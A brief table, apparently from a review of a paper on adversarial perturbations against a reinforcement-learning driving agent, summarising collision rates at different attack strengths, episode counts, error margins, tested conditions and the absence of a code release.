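| Collisions at other values of ε | 3.7% at 0.03 and 38.7% at 0.07, so harm rises with ε |
| Episodes and training runs | Five runs of 500 episodes, according to the text |
| Margin on the success rate | ±0.8 points if all episodes are independent, ±1.8 if the runs repeat the same 500 |
| Other conditions | Two more traffic densities and a continuous attack; no second manoeuvre |
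| Code and trained networks | No release mentioned |
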